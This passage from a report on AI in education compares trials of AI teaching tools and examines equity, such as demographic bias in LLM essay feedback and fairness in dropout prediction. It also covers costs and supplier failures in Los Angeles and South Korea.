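| Instructor made little or no use of the planned AI | 2 | 186 |
| Mistake in the random assignment | 1 | 22 |
| Total | 23 | 2,432 |

Only the largest exclusion, of exams in which students might use AI, deserves much suspicion. Li and colleagues had published their analysis plan in advance, but it had no rule about such exams because they had not foreseen the problem. The rule is sensible, since these exams cannot show what students learned. But the researchers added it later, and the margin of error for the class-level result runs from 0.02 to 0.51 SD, so a slightly different set of classes could have made the effect statistically insignificant. Dropping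 the two classes that barely used their AI could also have inflated the result, but the estimates were similar when the team put them back.

The higher figure, 0.32 SD, is also less reliable because students in the AI classes could refuse to share their scores, and on average about a fifth did. If weaker students refused more often, the remaining scores would overstate how well those classes did. The class averages include every student, so 0.26 SD is the safer estimate.

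Some of the gain may also have come from practice that closely resembled the exam. Among students who said what they liked about the AI, 49% mentioned practice and exam preparation, and one valued questions "close to the ones I could expect on the exam". This is an ordinary way to prepare, but doing well after such practice isn't the same as being able to solve unfamiliar problems.

Li and colleagues detected no change in engagement, measured by attendance, homework completion and activity on the course website, or in satisfaction, measured by course evaluations. Their estimates for satisfaction were slightly negative, at about -0.1 SD, with a margin of error that ran from about -0.3 to 0.1. The fall in motivation among the Turkish pupils was about the same size. A trial of this size could not have detected such a fall, so the American result does not show that instructor-designed AI avoids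 it. In the team's survey, 16 times as many students thought the AI had improved their course as thought it had made it worse, but only 41% of the students answered.

The trial did not measure how many hours instructors worked. Of the 25 instructors the team interviewed, nine described technical trouble or repeated adjustment. One rewrote a chatbot's instructions several times but could not stop it from giving away answers. Another instructor in the trial never introduced the AI because they lacked the time to make it accurate enough. The trial is therefore evidence of better teaching by instructors who kept control of their tools, but it does not show whether designing those tools made their jobs easier.

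### Why the results differ

Four differences between the trials could explain why AI helped in some and harmed in others: the task, how specific the help was, how much expertise a teacher needed to check it, and who designed the tool.

| Trial | What the AI produced | How specific it was | Who had to judge it | Effect on pupils' learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | Quizzes and ideas for activities | As specific as the teacher's request | Experienced specialists | Not measured |
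| Sungu and colleagues | Lecture notes, homework, exams | Fitted to the national curriculum | Stronger and weaker teachers | None on average; a loss under weaker teachers |
| Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales | Lesson plans | Fitted to a described class | Maths teachers with training | Early gain, unreliable |
| Wang and colleagues | Replies to a pupil's mistake | Fitted to one conversation | Tutors, many of them novices | More exit tickets passed; no significant end-of-year gain |
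| Google and Eedi | Whole tutoring chats | Fitted to one known mistake | Expert tutors | At least as good as human tutors |
| Li and colleagues | Coaching, practice, simulations | Fitted to one course | The instructors who designed it | Gain of 0.26 to 0.32 SD |

The English and Turkish results conflict less than they seem to, because the English experts reviewed materials while the Turkish pupils sat through the lessons. Both findings could be true of the same teacher if AI gave her worksheets that were sound but a little dull.

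The task probably matters because planning a lesson is partly a way of learning to teach it. Kirschner argues that a teacher comes to understand her material and pupils by choosing examples and anticipating mistakes, and loses that understanding if she hands over the planning. A tutor who chooses between three replies has already seen the pupil's mistake and still has to think about it. However, if the early gains in Bogotá hold up, AI planning isn't harmful in itself. The ShaIA teachers had to do some of that thinking before they got a plan.

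Specific help also leaves less for a teacher to add. Tutor CoPilot drew on experienced teachers' reasoning about the kind of mistake in front of the tutor, whereas the Turkish teachers' chatbot would produce almost anything on request. In the pupils' maths trial in Turkey, Bastani and colleagues found harm from a plain chatbot but none from one that had teachers' notes on each problem. But the teachers' chatbot had the national curriculum built in, so being specific to a syllabus was evidently not enough.

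Expertise is the most interesting of the four, because weaker tutors gained most from Tutor CoPilot, while pupils of weaker teachers in Turkey lost out. The results may differ because some AI output is harder to check. Even a novice can usually tell whether a one-line question about fractions makes sense, and she sees at once how the pupil responds. But to notice that lecture notes introduce an idea in the wrong order, she needs the knowledge that the notes were supposed to supply. If so, weaker teachers benefit most from AI when its output is short and easy to check, and are most at risk when it is long. However, the two trials defined "weaker" differently. The tutoring company rated its tutors by observing their sessions, while Sungu and colleagues used pupils' marks.

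Li and colleagues favour the last explanation. They argue that their instructors' tools did better than the standard chatbots and centrally designed products in earlier trials because instructors know their own students. This is probably part of the answer. But Li and colleagues never compared instructors' own designs with a ready-made tool, so their trial can't show that instructors' control was the reason these projects worked. Tutor CoPilot also helped, although researchers designed it centrally. The university instructors were also volunteers in technical subjects, many of them co-authors of the paper, with training and a platform that the team had built with Google. A school maths teacher with a full timetable typically has no such support.

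No study isolates any of these explanations. The Turkish trial and Tutor CoPilot differ in the task, the pupils' country and age, how specific the help was, how hard it was to check, and whether the teaching took place in a classroom or a chat window. Walker and colleagues reach the same conclusion about this pair. To separate the causes, researchers would have to vary them one at a time within a single trial. For instance, they could give every teacher the same planning tool and require a random half to revise each plan before printing it. Oreopoulos and colleagues did something similar for pupils by randomising an AI tutor and a mastery rule separately, but nobody has done it for teachers.

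The school's planning assistant is most like the Turkish chatbot, because the school would supply it and teachers would use it to generate materials. The head teacher can expect it to save some time, though probably much less than advertised. She has no good reason to expect better results, and she has some reason to worry about classes whose teachers are new or teaching outside their subject. If she buys it, she should ask pupils how interesting they find their lessons, both before teachers start using it and a term later, because her teachers may not notice a decline.

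## Equity and who gains

Equity is fairness in who gets access to a system, who benefits from it and who is harmed by it. Average results can hide unequal effects. When a Turkish school chain gave its teachers a chatbot, average exam results did not change, but the pupils of lower-performing teachers did worse. People who want AI to be fair can still disagree about whether a particular tool is fair, because they may be comparing different things.

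### Five readings of equity

The simplest reading of equity is equal access, meaning every pupil can use the tool on the same terms. A ministry can check this by counting licences and laptops. The nearest idea in philosophy is equality of resources, which Ronald Dworkin defended in 1981. He argued that a just society gives people equal resources and leaves them responsible for how they use them. Equal licences cover only part of his view, since he would also compensate people for disabilities.

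People who want equal benefit compare what pupils gain from the tool. Sen's view supports them, because he sees resources as only a means to what people can do, and two pupils may get very different use out of the same licence.

Equal gains would still leave pupils from poor families behind, because they start behind. Some people therefore take equity to mean narrowing gaps. John Rawls made the best-known case for this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), arguing that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever class they were born into.

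Derek Parfit doubted that gaps between people matter in themselves. His 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?* set out the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it. He compared being badly off to being high on a mountain, where people struggle to breathe whether or not anyone is lower down. On this view, equity means giving priority to the worst off.

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that everyone should have enough, and that if they did, it would not matter that some had more. Elizabeth Anderson and Debra Satz both applied this idea to schooling in 2007 and tied "enough" to what people need to live as equal citizens of a democracy. Someone still has to decide how much maths, for example, that standard requires.

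### One tool in two schools

Two invented schools adopt the same AI tutor. Each has a year group of 100 pupils, whose scores have a standard deviation (SD) of 1. The average score starts 0.25 SD above the national average in the well-funded school and 0.25 SD below it in the poor one. After a year, the tutor has raised scores by 0.30 SD in the well-funded school and 0.10 SD in the poor one. In this example, the government counts pupils as numerate if they score no lower than 0.5 SD below the old national average.

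| Reading of equity | What to compare | Result | Does the tutor pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal access | Who can use the tutor | Everyone in both schools | Yes |
| Equal benefit | Gain in each school | 0.30 SD against 0.10 SD | No |
| Narrowing gaps | Distance between the averages | Grows from 0.50 to 0.70 SD | No |
| Priority to the worst off | Gains, with extra weight for the poor school | Both schools gain | Yes, unless another option does more for the poor school |
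| Enough for everyone | Pupils below the numeracy standard | Falls from 40 to 36 in the poor school and from 23 to 15 in the other | Yes |

The verdicts change again if the government can choose another tutor, one that adds 0.12 SD in the well-funded school and 0.20 SD in the poor one. The first tutor produces the larger total gain, 0.40 against 0.32. If a gain in the poor school counts double, the second tutor is slightly better, by 0.52 to 0.50. Someone who looks only at the worse-off school would clearly choose the second tutor. Rawls's difference principle works this way, although he meant it for the basic institutions of a society, not for software. But someone who wants everyone to have enough would narrowly prefer the first tutor, which leaves 51 pupils below the standard instead of 52.

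The "enough for everyone" reading favours the first tutor here, even though that tutor does less for poor pupils and the reading sounds like the one most favourable to them. The first tutor's gain in the well-funded school is large enough to bring eight pupils there over the line, and it brings four over in the poor school. The second tutor brings over four in the well-funded school and seven in the poor one. Every pupil who crosses the line counts equally under this reading, so the first tutor comes out ahead by 12 pupils to 11.

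### The levelling-down objection

Parfit objects that caring about gaps in themselves gives people a reason to make some worse off and nobody better off. Taking the first tutor away from both schools would shrink the gap from 0.70 SD back to 0.50, but the poor school's pupils would lose the 0.10 SD they had gained. If equity required this, it would be hard to justify to those pupils' parents.

Egalitarians usually reply that they value other things besides equality. A wider gap is a reason against the tutor, but better maths in both schools is a reason for it, and the second reason can be stronger. This reply is sound but incomplete, because it gives no method for weighing the two reasons.

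More interestingly, Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift reply that education is partly a positional good, meaning that its value to one person depends on how much others have. Before the tutor arrived, the average pupil in the poor school would have outscored 31 of the well-funded school's 100 pupils. Afterwards she outscores 24. She knows more maths than before, but if both schools' pupils apply for the same college places, her chances have fallen. She is worse off in that competition, so the levelling-down objection doesn't apply to it.

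How to judge unequal gains depends on what pupils will use the skill for. A pupil who can now check a payslip is better off however well other pupils do, and it would be wrong to deny her that because someone else gained more. But when pupils compete for limited places in an exam, the gap itself can harm those who gained less. A government can also usually do more than accept or reject the tutor. It could find out why the poor school gained less and, if its teachers had no time for training, pay for that time.

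### Identical essays, different feedback

The tutor in the two schools treated all pupils alike, but AI can also treat pupils differently because of who they are or are assumed to be. *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) tested this with 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders (aged about 13 or 14). Four language models were asked to comment on each essay as a teacher would, then asked again with one added sentence about the writer, for example that the student was Black, was female, had a learning disability or was an English language learner. The essays stayed the same, so the label must have caused any systematic change in the comments.

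For each label, Tan and colleagues found the 20 words that most distinguished the comments written under that label, and measured how often those words appeared. When the prompt labelled the writer as an English learner, words such as "spelling", "verb" and "tense" made up 8.7% of the meaningful words in the comments, against 4.9% without the label. Words such as "evidence", "argument" and "reasoning" became rarer. Writers labelled Hispanic also got more corrections of their English, though the prompt did not describe them as speaking another language. For writers labelled Black, the models wrote more about personal experience and gave more praise and less criticism. The models more often told writers labelled White to keep themselves out of the essay and stick to evidence.

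Writers labelled as having a learning disability got more encouragement and advice to write shorter, simpler sentences, but less advice on how to strengthen their arguments. That feedback might suit one pupil with dyslexia and be useless to another who spells poorly but has an excellent argument.

*Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) found the problem even when the models were told nothing about the writer. Swapping gendered words in an essay, such as "he" for "she", changed the feedback, with small to medium effects. Tan and colleagues also found some shifts when they used only first names that suggest a race or gender, but these were smaller and less consistent than with explicit labels.

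Neither audit measured whether pupils learned less. Tan and colleagues also used models that companies have since replaced, and the most recent from OpenAI was GPT-4o. Teachers do want some adaptation, since accessibility for different learners was among the most common criteria at the Stanford summit of maths educators. A newcomer to English may well need help with verbs, but the extra comments on verbs came with fewer comments on evidence and reasoning.

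A teacher who tells a lesson planner that four pupils are new to the language may get them a worksheet that is easier to read, or one with easier maths. She can find out which by asking for the worksheet with and without that detail and comparing the questions. If she wants simpler wording and equally hard problems, she should say so in the request.

### Why a risk score cannot be fair in every way

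A dropout predictor also treats pupils differently, but deliberately, because it is meant to pick some of them out. It could still be unfair to a group, and a school can check this in at least two plausible ways. The scores are calibrated across groups if the same score means the same risk in every group. Error rates are equal if the system misses the same share of future dropouts in each group and wrongly flags the same share of pupils who will finish. When the groups' dropout rates differ, a system generally can't meet both standards, though both sound like things any school would demand.

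Suppose a school has two groups of 100 pupils. In group A, 20 will drop out, and in group B, 40 will. The software labels each pupil high-risk or low-risk. In both groups, 60% of high-risk pupils and 10% of low-risk pupils drop out, so the software is calibrated.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high-risk | 20 | 60 |
| ...of whom leave | 12 | 36 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 40 |
| ...of whom leave | 8 | 4 |
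| Share of future dropouts missed | 8 of 20 (40%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| Share of finishers wrongly flagged | 8 of 80 (10%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |

Among pupils who will finish school, those in group B are four times as likely as those in group A to get a false alarm, while among pupils who will leave early, those in group A are four times as likely as those in group B to go unnoticed.

The school could insist on equal error rates instead. If the software misses 25% of dropouts and wrongly flags 20% of finishers in both groups, it flags 31 pupils in group A, of whom 15 leave, and 42 in group B, of whom 30 leave. A flagged pupil then has a 48% risk of leaving in group A and a 71% risk in group B, so a counsellor who treats all flags alike will underestimate the risk to group B.

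The conflict doesn't come from bad software. Let $p$ be the share of a group that drops out, $r$ the share of flagged pupils who do drop out, $m$ the share of dropouts that the software misses, and $f$ the share of finishers whom it wrongly flags. Among $N$ pupils, the software correctly flags $Np(1-m)$. Each correct flag comes with $(1-r)/r$ false alarms on average, and there are $N(1-p)$ finishers to share them, so

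$$f = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-r}{r}\cdot(1-m)$$

If two groups have the same $r$ and $m$ but different dropout rates $p$, then $f$ has to differ. The only exception is a flag that is never wrong, which makes $r$ equal to 1. Alexandra Chouldechova published this equation in 2017 in work on predicting reoffending. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result in 2016 for scores with many levels.

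A school therefore has to decide which error matters more, and that depends on what happens to flagged pupils. If they talk with a counsellor, a false alarm does little harm and a miss does a lot, so the school should worry most about the 40% of group A's dropouts whom the system doesn't flag. If the school moves flagged pupils into a lower track, the 40% of group B's finishers whom the system wrongly flags have the stronger complaint.

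### Wisconsin's dropout scores

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which estimated each middle school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It used more than 40 pieces of information, including race and family income. The system labeled pupils high-risk if their estimated chance was below 78.5% after allowing for a margin of error.

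*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions for about 215,000 pupils with their outcomes. Nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, against 83% of moderate-risk pupils and just under 70% of high-risk pupils. The scores sorted pupils well, but most pupils with the worst label still graduated on time. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) describes that label as wrong nearly three quarters of the time. That is a little harsh, because the cut-off for the label was a risk of roughly one in five, which isn't a forecast that the pupil would leave. But a teacher could easily have read a red label beside a pupil's name as a forecast, and administrators told The Markup that they had received little training.

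The same score meant different levels of risk for different groups. Perdomo and colleagues found that among pupils with an actual 80% chance of graduating on time, White pupils scored around 35 out of 100 and others around 60. A lower score meant a higher predicted risk, so a counsellor starting with the lowest scores would have reached White pupils before equally at-risk pupils of other races. Pupils with disabilities or from low-income families would also have been reached after others at equal risk.

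The Markup, however, reports that the predictions were wrong significantly more often for Black and Hispanic pupils. Both findings can be true if the errors The Markup counted were false alarms about pupils who went on to graduate. In 2019–20, over 94% of White pupils graduated on time, compared with 75% of Black pupils. The software flags more future graduates in a group with a higher dropout rate, as in group B, and this can happen even if it exaggerates White pupils' risk.

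Perdomo and colleagues also tested whether the high-risk label helped by comparing pupils just on either side of the cut-off, who were nearly identical except for the label. The label seemed to raise the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from 2 points worse to nearly 12 points better. This estimate is too uncertain to establish whether the label helped, so The Markup's summary that the system had no effect is too strong.

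Part of the reason may be that labelling pupils doesn't in itself help them. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state never told schools what to do with the scores and didn't systematically record what they did. In Racine, middle schools once used the scores to choose pupils for a programme that included sending disruptive pupils to a separate classroom.

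The most damaging finding was that the state may not have needed individual scores. Perdomo and colleagues calculate that choosing pupils by facts about their school and district, such as size, budget and average income, would have targeted help just as well. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. The education department had originally asked, in 2011, for $20 million to send directly to struggling districts, and it turned to prediction after the governor cut the money. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues more generally that dropout prediction, however accurate, reproduces structural injustice because it locates the problem in the pupil. The Wisconsin results support this for a state with very unequal districts, but Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming the same of places with a different geography, such as New York City.

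The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (DPI) withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. It told districts that it was pausing the system to explore tools that would meet schools' current needs.

### England's calculated grades

England's 2020 exam algorithm is the best-known case of a formula deciding pupils' grades, though it was not AI in the modern sense. After the government cancelled exams because of Covid-19, teachers sent the regulator, Ofqual, a predicted grade for each pupil and a ranking of pupils in each subject. For larger groups, Ofqual mostly did not use the predicted grades. It used each school's recent results, adjusted for how well that year's pupils had done when younger, to work out how many of each grade the school should get, then assigned the grades in rank order.

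An outstanding pupil at a school that rarely got top grades could therefore be denied one because of earlier pupils' results. When a school entered only a few pupils for a subject, Ofqual used the teachers' grades, because statistics on so few pupils are unreliable. Teachers' grades were generous and private schools have more small classes, so the exception favoured them. By Ofqual's figures, the share of A-level entries with an A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points in private schools and by 2 points in comprehensives. Ofqual lowered nearly 40% of teachers' A-level grades. Four days after publishing the results, the government gave way and let pupils keep their teacher's grade if it was higher.

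Ofqual reasonably wanted to limit grade inflation, since teachers' grades would have raised the share of As and A*s from about 25% to about 38%. Its formula kept national results close to those of earlier years, and Ofqual's own checks found no general bias against pupils from poorer families. But pupils objected that the formula had judged them by their school, which those checks could not detect. Wisconsin's scores and England's grades both relied heavily on a pupil's surroundings, which are a sensible basis for deciding which schools need money but a poor one for deciding what an individual pupil deserves.

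### Who has gained so far

We still know almost nothing about whether generative AI widens or narrows gaps between pupils. Walker and colleagues found little new evidence in their November 2026 review. There is better evidence on which schools have organised themselves to use AI, but it does not show which pupils learn more.

For *AI Diffusion Gaps*, Campos and Singleton (2026) surveyed 1,254 American school principals between December 2025 and February 2026. About 90% said their teachers were using AI by June 2025, up from 6% three years earlier. Because use was so common, Campos and Singleton measured what they call integration, using an index of seven things that include written policies, staff training, AI tutoring and guidance for pupils. Schools with more disadvantaged pupils scored lower, by 0.07 to 0.11 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in disadvantage.

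That gap is small, and its meaning is uncertain. Private schools, which are not usually considered deprived, scored about 0.4 SD below ordinary state schools. A low score may reflect caution as well as neglect, and trials of AI tutors have had mixed results, so some pupils in low-scoring schools may have lost nothing. School district size explained about a third of the gap. Principals' enthusiasm strongly predicted integration, but neither it nor spending per pupil explained why disadvantaged schools lagged. A large district can write one policy and train everybody, while a small one may have nobody to do this work.

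The most encouraging result on learning comes from Taipei. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed 770 pupils in ten high schools through a five-month Python programming course. All the pupils had the same chatbot tutor, which held back answers until a pupil had made a real effort. Half the pupils, chosen at random, worked through a fixed series of exercises from easy to hard. For the other half, software estimated what each pupil had mastered and picked the difficulty of the next exercise. The estimate was based partly on a language model's analysis of the pupil's code and conversations with the tutor.

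The pupils with adaptive exercises scored 0.15 standard deviations (SD) higher in a written exam without devices. Beginners gained 0.215 SD, while pupils who already knew some Python gained 0.008 SD. The gain was 0.173 SD in less selective schools and 0.039 SD in more selective ones. This pattern is the reverse of the one in the invented example, and the software would satisfy every interpretation of equity except the one that requires strictly equal benefit.

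The evidence for this pattern is weaker than these figures suggest. Chung and colleagues tested directly whether the effect differed between beginners and other pupils, and the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference between the two kinds of school was far from significant and could easily be due to chance. Selectivity is also not the same as poverty. Because every pupil had the chatbot, the trial doesn't show whether chatbots narrow gaps, only that a better order of exercises may help beginners more.

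The World Bank's *The AI skills divide in Europe and Central Asia*, by contrast, concludes from a readiness assessment in Bulgaria, Romania and Türkiye that AI amplifies existing inequalities. It argues that pupils with strong digital and critical skills get more out of AI, and that these skills vary widely between town and country and between richer and poorer families. In a study from the Stanford review that partly supports this, Anand and Idan found that American undergraduates who were better at prompting and checking a chatbot learned more from it, although their prior knowledge and grades made no difference. But the World Bank team did not run a trial, so their claim is a well-informed prediction. They urge governments to test tools with randomised trials before a national rollout.

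Language could decide who benefits before any of these skills matter. Developers train many systems mainly on English. In *Education-Centered Critical Policy Analysis of AI*, Nyaaba, Bugri and colleagues (2026) describe classrooms in Ghana where pupils move between their home languages and lessons in English, and where developers lack enough recorded speech and annotated text in Ghanaian languages to build good tools. They find that Ghana's national AI strategy mentions local-language data but says little about how teachers should use AI in multilingual classes. Some countries have made more progress. According to the World Bank, Bulgaria has a language model trained on Bulgarian, and an assistant for Turkish teachers translates for Syrian refugee children. Translating lessons is worthwhile, but pupils also need software that understands their own questions.

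It is especially hard to tell how a tool affects pupils with disabilities, because any one trial includes few of them. If a year group of 180 has 24 pupils with a learning disability and the school gives a chatbot to half of them, each group has 12 pupils, and the margin of error on the chatbot's effect is about 0.8 SD in either direction. The tool could seriously harm these pupils without the school detecting it in their exam marks. Schools would have to pool their results to find out. Until they do, a school can still check whether a blind pupil can operate the chatbot with her screen reader, and whether a pupil who types slowly runs out of time before finishing her question.

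## Sustainability and what the benefits cost

A tool that helps poorer pupils this year will not narrow a gap for long if their school can't afford it next year. Affordability is one meaning of sustainability. People who write frameworks also use the word for learning that lasts, for independence from a supplier and for energy use, and a product can do well on one of these and badly on another. The maths chatbot could teach well, cost little, use hardly any electricity and then vanish in March because the company has run out of money. So a school has four separate questions to ask:

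- Does the learning last?
- Can the school keep paying, in staff time as well as money?
- Could the school carry on if the supplier failed, or changed the model, the price or the terms?
- How much energy and water does the system use?

### Which frameworks mean which

The European Commission uses the term "sustainability" in two ways. Near the start of its guidelines, it wants teachers to judge whether AI applications are "sustainable in the long term", but it doesn't specify what has to last. In its sets of questions, it puts sustainability under societal and environmental wellbeing.

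The Open University's *Responsible by Design* (2026), a guide for staff at the British distance-learning university, includes sustainability as one of its six headings. The guide uses the term to mean that AI serves a clear teaching purpose and that its environmental impact is proportionate to the benefit. Linking the two makes sense because energy used on an activity with no teaching purpose is wasted. But this definition leaves out suppliers' finances, so a course team could follow the advice while relying on a supplier that is about to go bankrupt.

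| Framework | Lasting learning | Ability to keep paying | Dependence on a supplier | Energy and water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Possibly, under "long term" | Value for money in pilots | Warns that suppliers may control more of the data than schools do | Questions for teachers and schools |
| The Open University | A later task without AI | Avoid unnecessary reliance on paid tools | Test tasks on several tools | Use AI at defined points; question the need for images and video |
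| UNESCO ministers' declaration | Not under this heading | Full cost, including training and exchange rates | Cost of switching to another system | Not under this heading |

The first question, whether learning lasts, matters most in judging whether a purchase was worthwhile. There is little evidence on it because the longest follow-up in the trials of learners was 45 days.

### What a gain costs

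Economists compare programmes by cost-effectiveness, the gain that a given amount of money buys:

$$E = \frac{d}{C}$$

Here $d$ is the effect size and $C$ is the cost per pupil in hundreds of dollars, so $E$ is the gain in SD per $100.

Two trials in Chicago secondary schools, which Jonathan Guryan and colleagues published in 2023, are a good benchmark for human tutoring. Tutors worked with two pupils at a time, every school day, for a year. Maths scores rose by 0.18 to 0.40 SD, at a cost of around $4,000 per pupil. The two-year Tennessee trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor, found gains of 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year. Khan Academy has charged American families $44 a year for Khanmigo, and school districts negotiate their own prices.

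| | Gain (SD) | Cost per pupil | Gain per $100 (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily human tutoring | 0.18 to 0.40 | about $4,000 | 0.005 to 0.010 |
| Khan Academy practice with Khanmigo | 0.06 to 0.08 | $44 | 0.14 to 0.18 |
| What Khanmigo adds to practice without AI | about 0 | $44 | about 0 |

Based on the second row, the AI tutor is at least 14 times as cost-effective as a human tutor. But Oreopoulos and Low point out that pupils gain about as much from free Khan Academy practice without AI, so the school may be paying $44 for no additional gain.

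Nobody could prove that Khanmigo has no effect, though. To match the human tutors' gain per dollar, it would only have to add 0.002 to 0.004 SD, and a trial would need about 1.7 million pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.003 SD. When a licence is this cheap, gain per dollar is close to useless for deciding whether to buy it, because any effect above zero looks cost-effective.

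The ratio also leaves out the size of each pupil's gain. A pupil who is far behind in maths may need 0.3 SD, and using four chatbots wouldn't give her that. Licences for all 900 pupils at the invented school would cost $39,600, which would also pay for daily tutoring for ten pupils. Someone who gives priority to the worst off could reasonably choose to tutor the ten pupils furthest behind, even though the licences would produce a larger total gain.

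Both sets of figures probably overstate what the programmes would achieve in wider use. The Tennessee pupils used Khanmigo in daily remedial sessions with staff present, so licensing it for homework may achieve less. Human tutoring also becomes less effective at scale, and a 2024 analysis of 265 trials by Matthew Kraft and colleagues found much smaller effects in large programmes than in small ones. However, the Chicago gains persisted into later years, which no trial has shown for a chatbot.

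AI may be more useful for making human tutoring cheaper than for replacing it. The Tutor CoPilot trial did not show that the gains weaker tutors made with the tool would last, but if they did, a tutoring company could hire less experienced people without harming pupils.

### Opportunity cost

The opportunity cost of a purchase is the best thing the school could have done with the same money or time. For the maths chatbot, that includes teachers' time. Suppose each of the school's six maths teachers spends 12 hours in training and an hour a week for 38 weeks reading the chatbot's reports. If an hour of a teacher's time costs $40, that adds $12,000, or 30%, to the $39,600, and it won't appear on the company's invoice.

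The lesson time a chatbot takes up could matter much more than its price. If every class gives up one of its four weekly maths lessons to the chatbot, each pupil loses 38 lessons a year with a teacher. To justify that loss, the chatbot has to teach pupils more in those lessons than the teacher would have, even if the licence is free. GPT Base, the plain chatbot in the Turkish maths trial, lowered exam marks, so it would not have been worth using at any price.

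People often use the idea of opportunity cost loosely. The Daily Bruin opinion column *LAUSD’s AI misstep shows what happens when technology comes before students* (2026) compares the $6 million Los Angeles chatbot project with planned cuts to programmes for Black pupils and high-need schools, and a former pupil suggests spending on school supplies and better lunches instead. The complaint is fair, but the district had paid $3 million, which is about $7 per pupil, or half of one percent of the $600 million budget for its neediest schools. That money would not have prevented the cuts, though it would have paid for daily tutoring for about 750 pupils.

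### Los Angeles and the supplier that collapsed

In March 2024 the Los Angeles Unified School District, the second largest in the United States, launched Ed, a chatbot built by a start-up called AllHere. The superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, called it a personal assistant that would answer families' questions about grades and tests in several languages and help improve attendance and results. *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief’s Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026) reports that AllHere soon furloughed nearly all its employees and its chief executive left. A whistleblower also raised alarms about how the company handled pupils' data.

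The district dropped AllHere about three months after the launch, according to PBS's *Los Angeles schools superintendent resigns after FBI search*. AllHere filed for bankruptcy in September 2024. Two months later federal prosecutors charged its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft, alleging that she defrauded investors (U.S. Department of Justice, *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors*, 2024). Education Week (2026) reports that she has pleaded not guilty and that the $3 million was for services AllHere did provide.

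The affair continued for two years after the chatbot ended. In February 2026 the FBI searched Carvalho's home and office, and he resigned in June. He denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged him when he resigned.

Peetz Stephens and colleagues quote experts who advise districts to vet suppliers thoroughly, involve several people in the decision, test a tool with a small group first, and distrust any company whose product is supposed to do everything. This advice is sensible, but vetting can miss serious problems. If the charges are true, AllHere deceived investors, who had more reason than a school to study its finances. A school should therefore also plan for the possibility that a supplier will fail after passing every check.

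The district's earlier troubles suggest that AI wasn't the main cause. In 2013 it announced plans to give an iPad to each of its 650,000 pupils, but the project faltered because the rollout was slow, classrooms made little use of the iPads and teachers lacked training. The FBI investigated the iPad contracts too, and no charges followed.

### South Korea and the customer that changed its mind

In South Korea, the government withdrew from an AI textbook programme while its suppliers were still in business. The education ministry announced the digital textbooks in June 2023, with subjects such as maths and English to start in 2025. They would assess each pupil's level, adapt the teaching to it and give teachers the data. Herald Business' *Publishers sue state over AI textbook reversal* puts public spending on preparation between 2023 and 2025 at 1.41 trillion won (about $910 million). Publishers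 say they invested another 800 billion won.

The government committed to the textbooks without knowing what it would cost to keep using them. In 2024 the parliament's research service estimated that subscriptions for 2025 to 2028 would cost between 1.93 and 6.62 trillion won. State auditors later found that the ministry had skipped the pilot phase and issued certification notices before it had set technical standards. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Digital Textbook Pushed Forward Without Feedback or Pilot Program* reports that the ministry also had not asked pupils, parents and teachers for their views.

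The ministry had planned to make the textbooks compulsory but then let schools choose, and only about a third adopted them. In those schools, between March and May 2025, an average of 8.1% of pupils used the textbooks on ten or more days, and 60% never logged in. At that rate, a school that pays $10 per pupil spends about $123 for each regular user. Privacy International's *AI-powered textbooks fail to make the grade in South Korea* describes software glitches, factual errors and teachers who reported more work instead of less.

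In August 2025, after a change of president, South Korea's National Assembly reclassified AI textbooks as supplementary material. This ended government funding, so schools that wanted to keep using them had to pay for subscriptions themselves, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Textbooks Downgraded to 'Materials'*. Adoption fell from 37% of schools to under 20%, according to Privacy International. "It's now almost impossible to use them in class," one computer science teacher said in Asia News Network's *South Korea pulls plug on AI textbooks*.

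More than ten publishers sued the ministry for 200 billion won in June 2026. They blame their losses on the change of policy, and they have a point, since they built what the government asked for. But most pupils in the adopting schools had ignored the textbooks before parliament acted. Three months is a short time to judge a new textbook, though a pilot could have revealed the same problem for far less money.

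Neither case is evidence about whether AI can teach, because nobody reported a trial of what pupils learned from Ed or the Korean textbooks. So even the people who paid for them can't say what the pupils lost when the projects ended.

### Depending on a supplier

A school can also run into trouble when its supplier is doing well. *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use* (Blume, 2026) reports that the Los Angeles school district paused pupils' use of generative AI in September 2026. Two months later Google announced that schools could not use its search engine unless they opted in to AI. *How will LAUSD respond to Google's AI mandate?* (Yu, 2026) reports that the district was reviewing the announcement. A district that has built its lessons around one company's products can't easily refuse such a change.

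The maths chatbot would depend on at least two companies, the one that sells it and the one that runs the language model underneath. Either could raise its price, and the second could retire the model, so that the product changes after the school has tested it. The school could protect itself by asking for these terms in the contract:

- a fixed price for longer than the first year
- notice of any change of model, and a right to leave without penalty if the school objects
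- a copy of pupils' work and teachers' materials in a format that other software can open
- proof that the company has deleted pupils' data when the contract ends or the company fails

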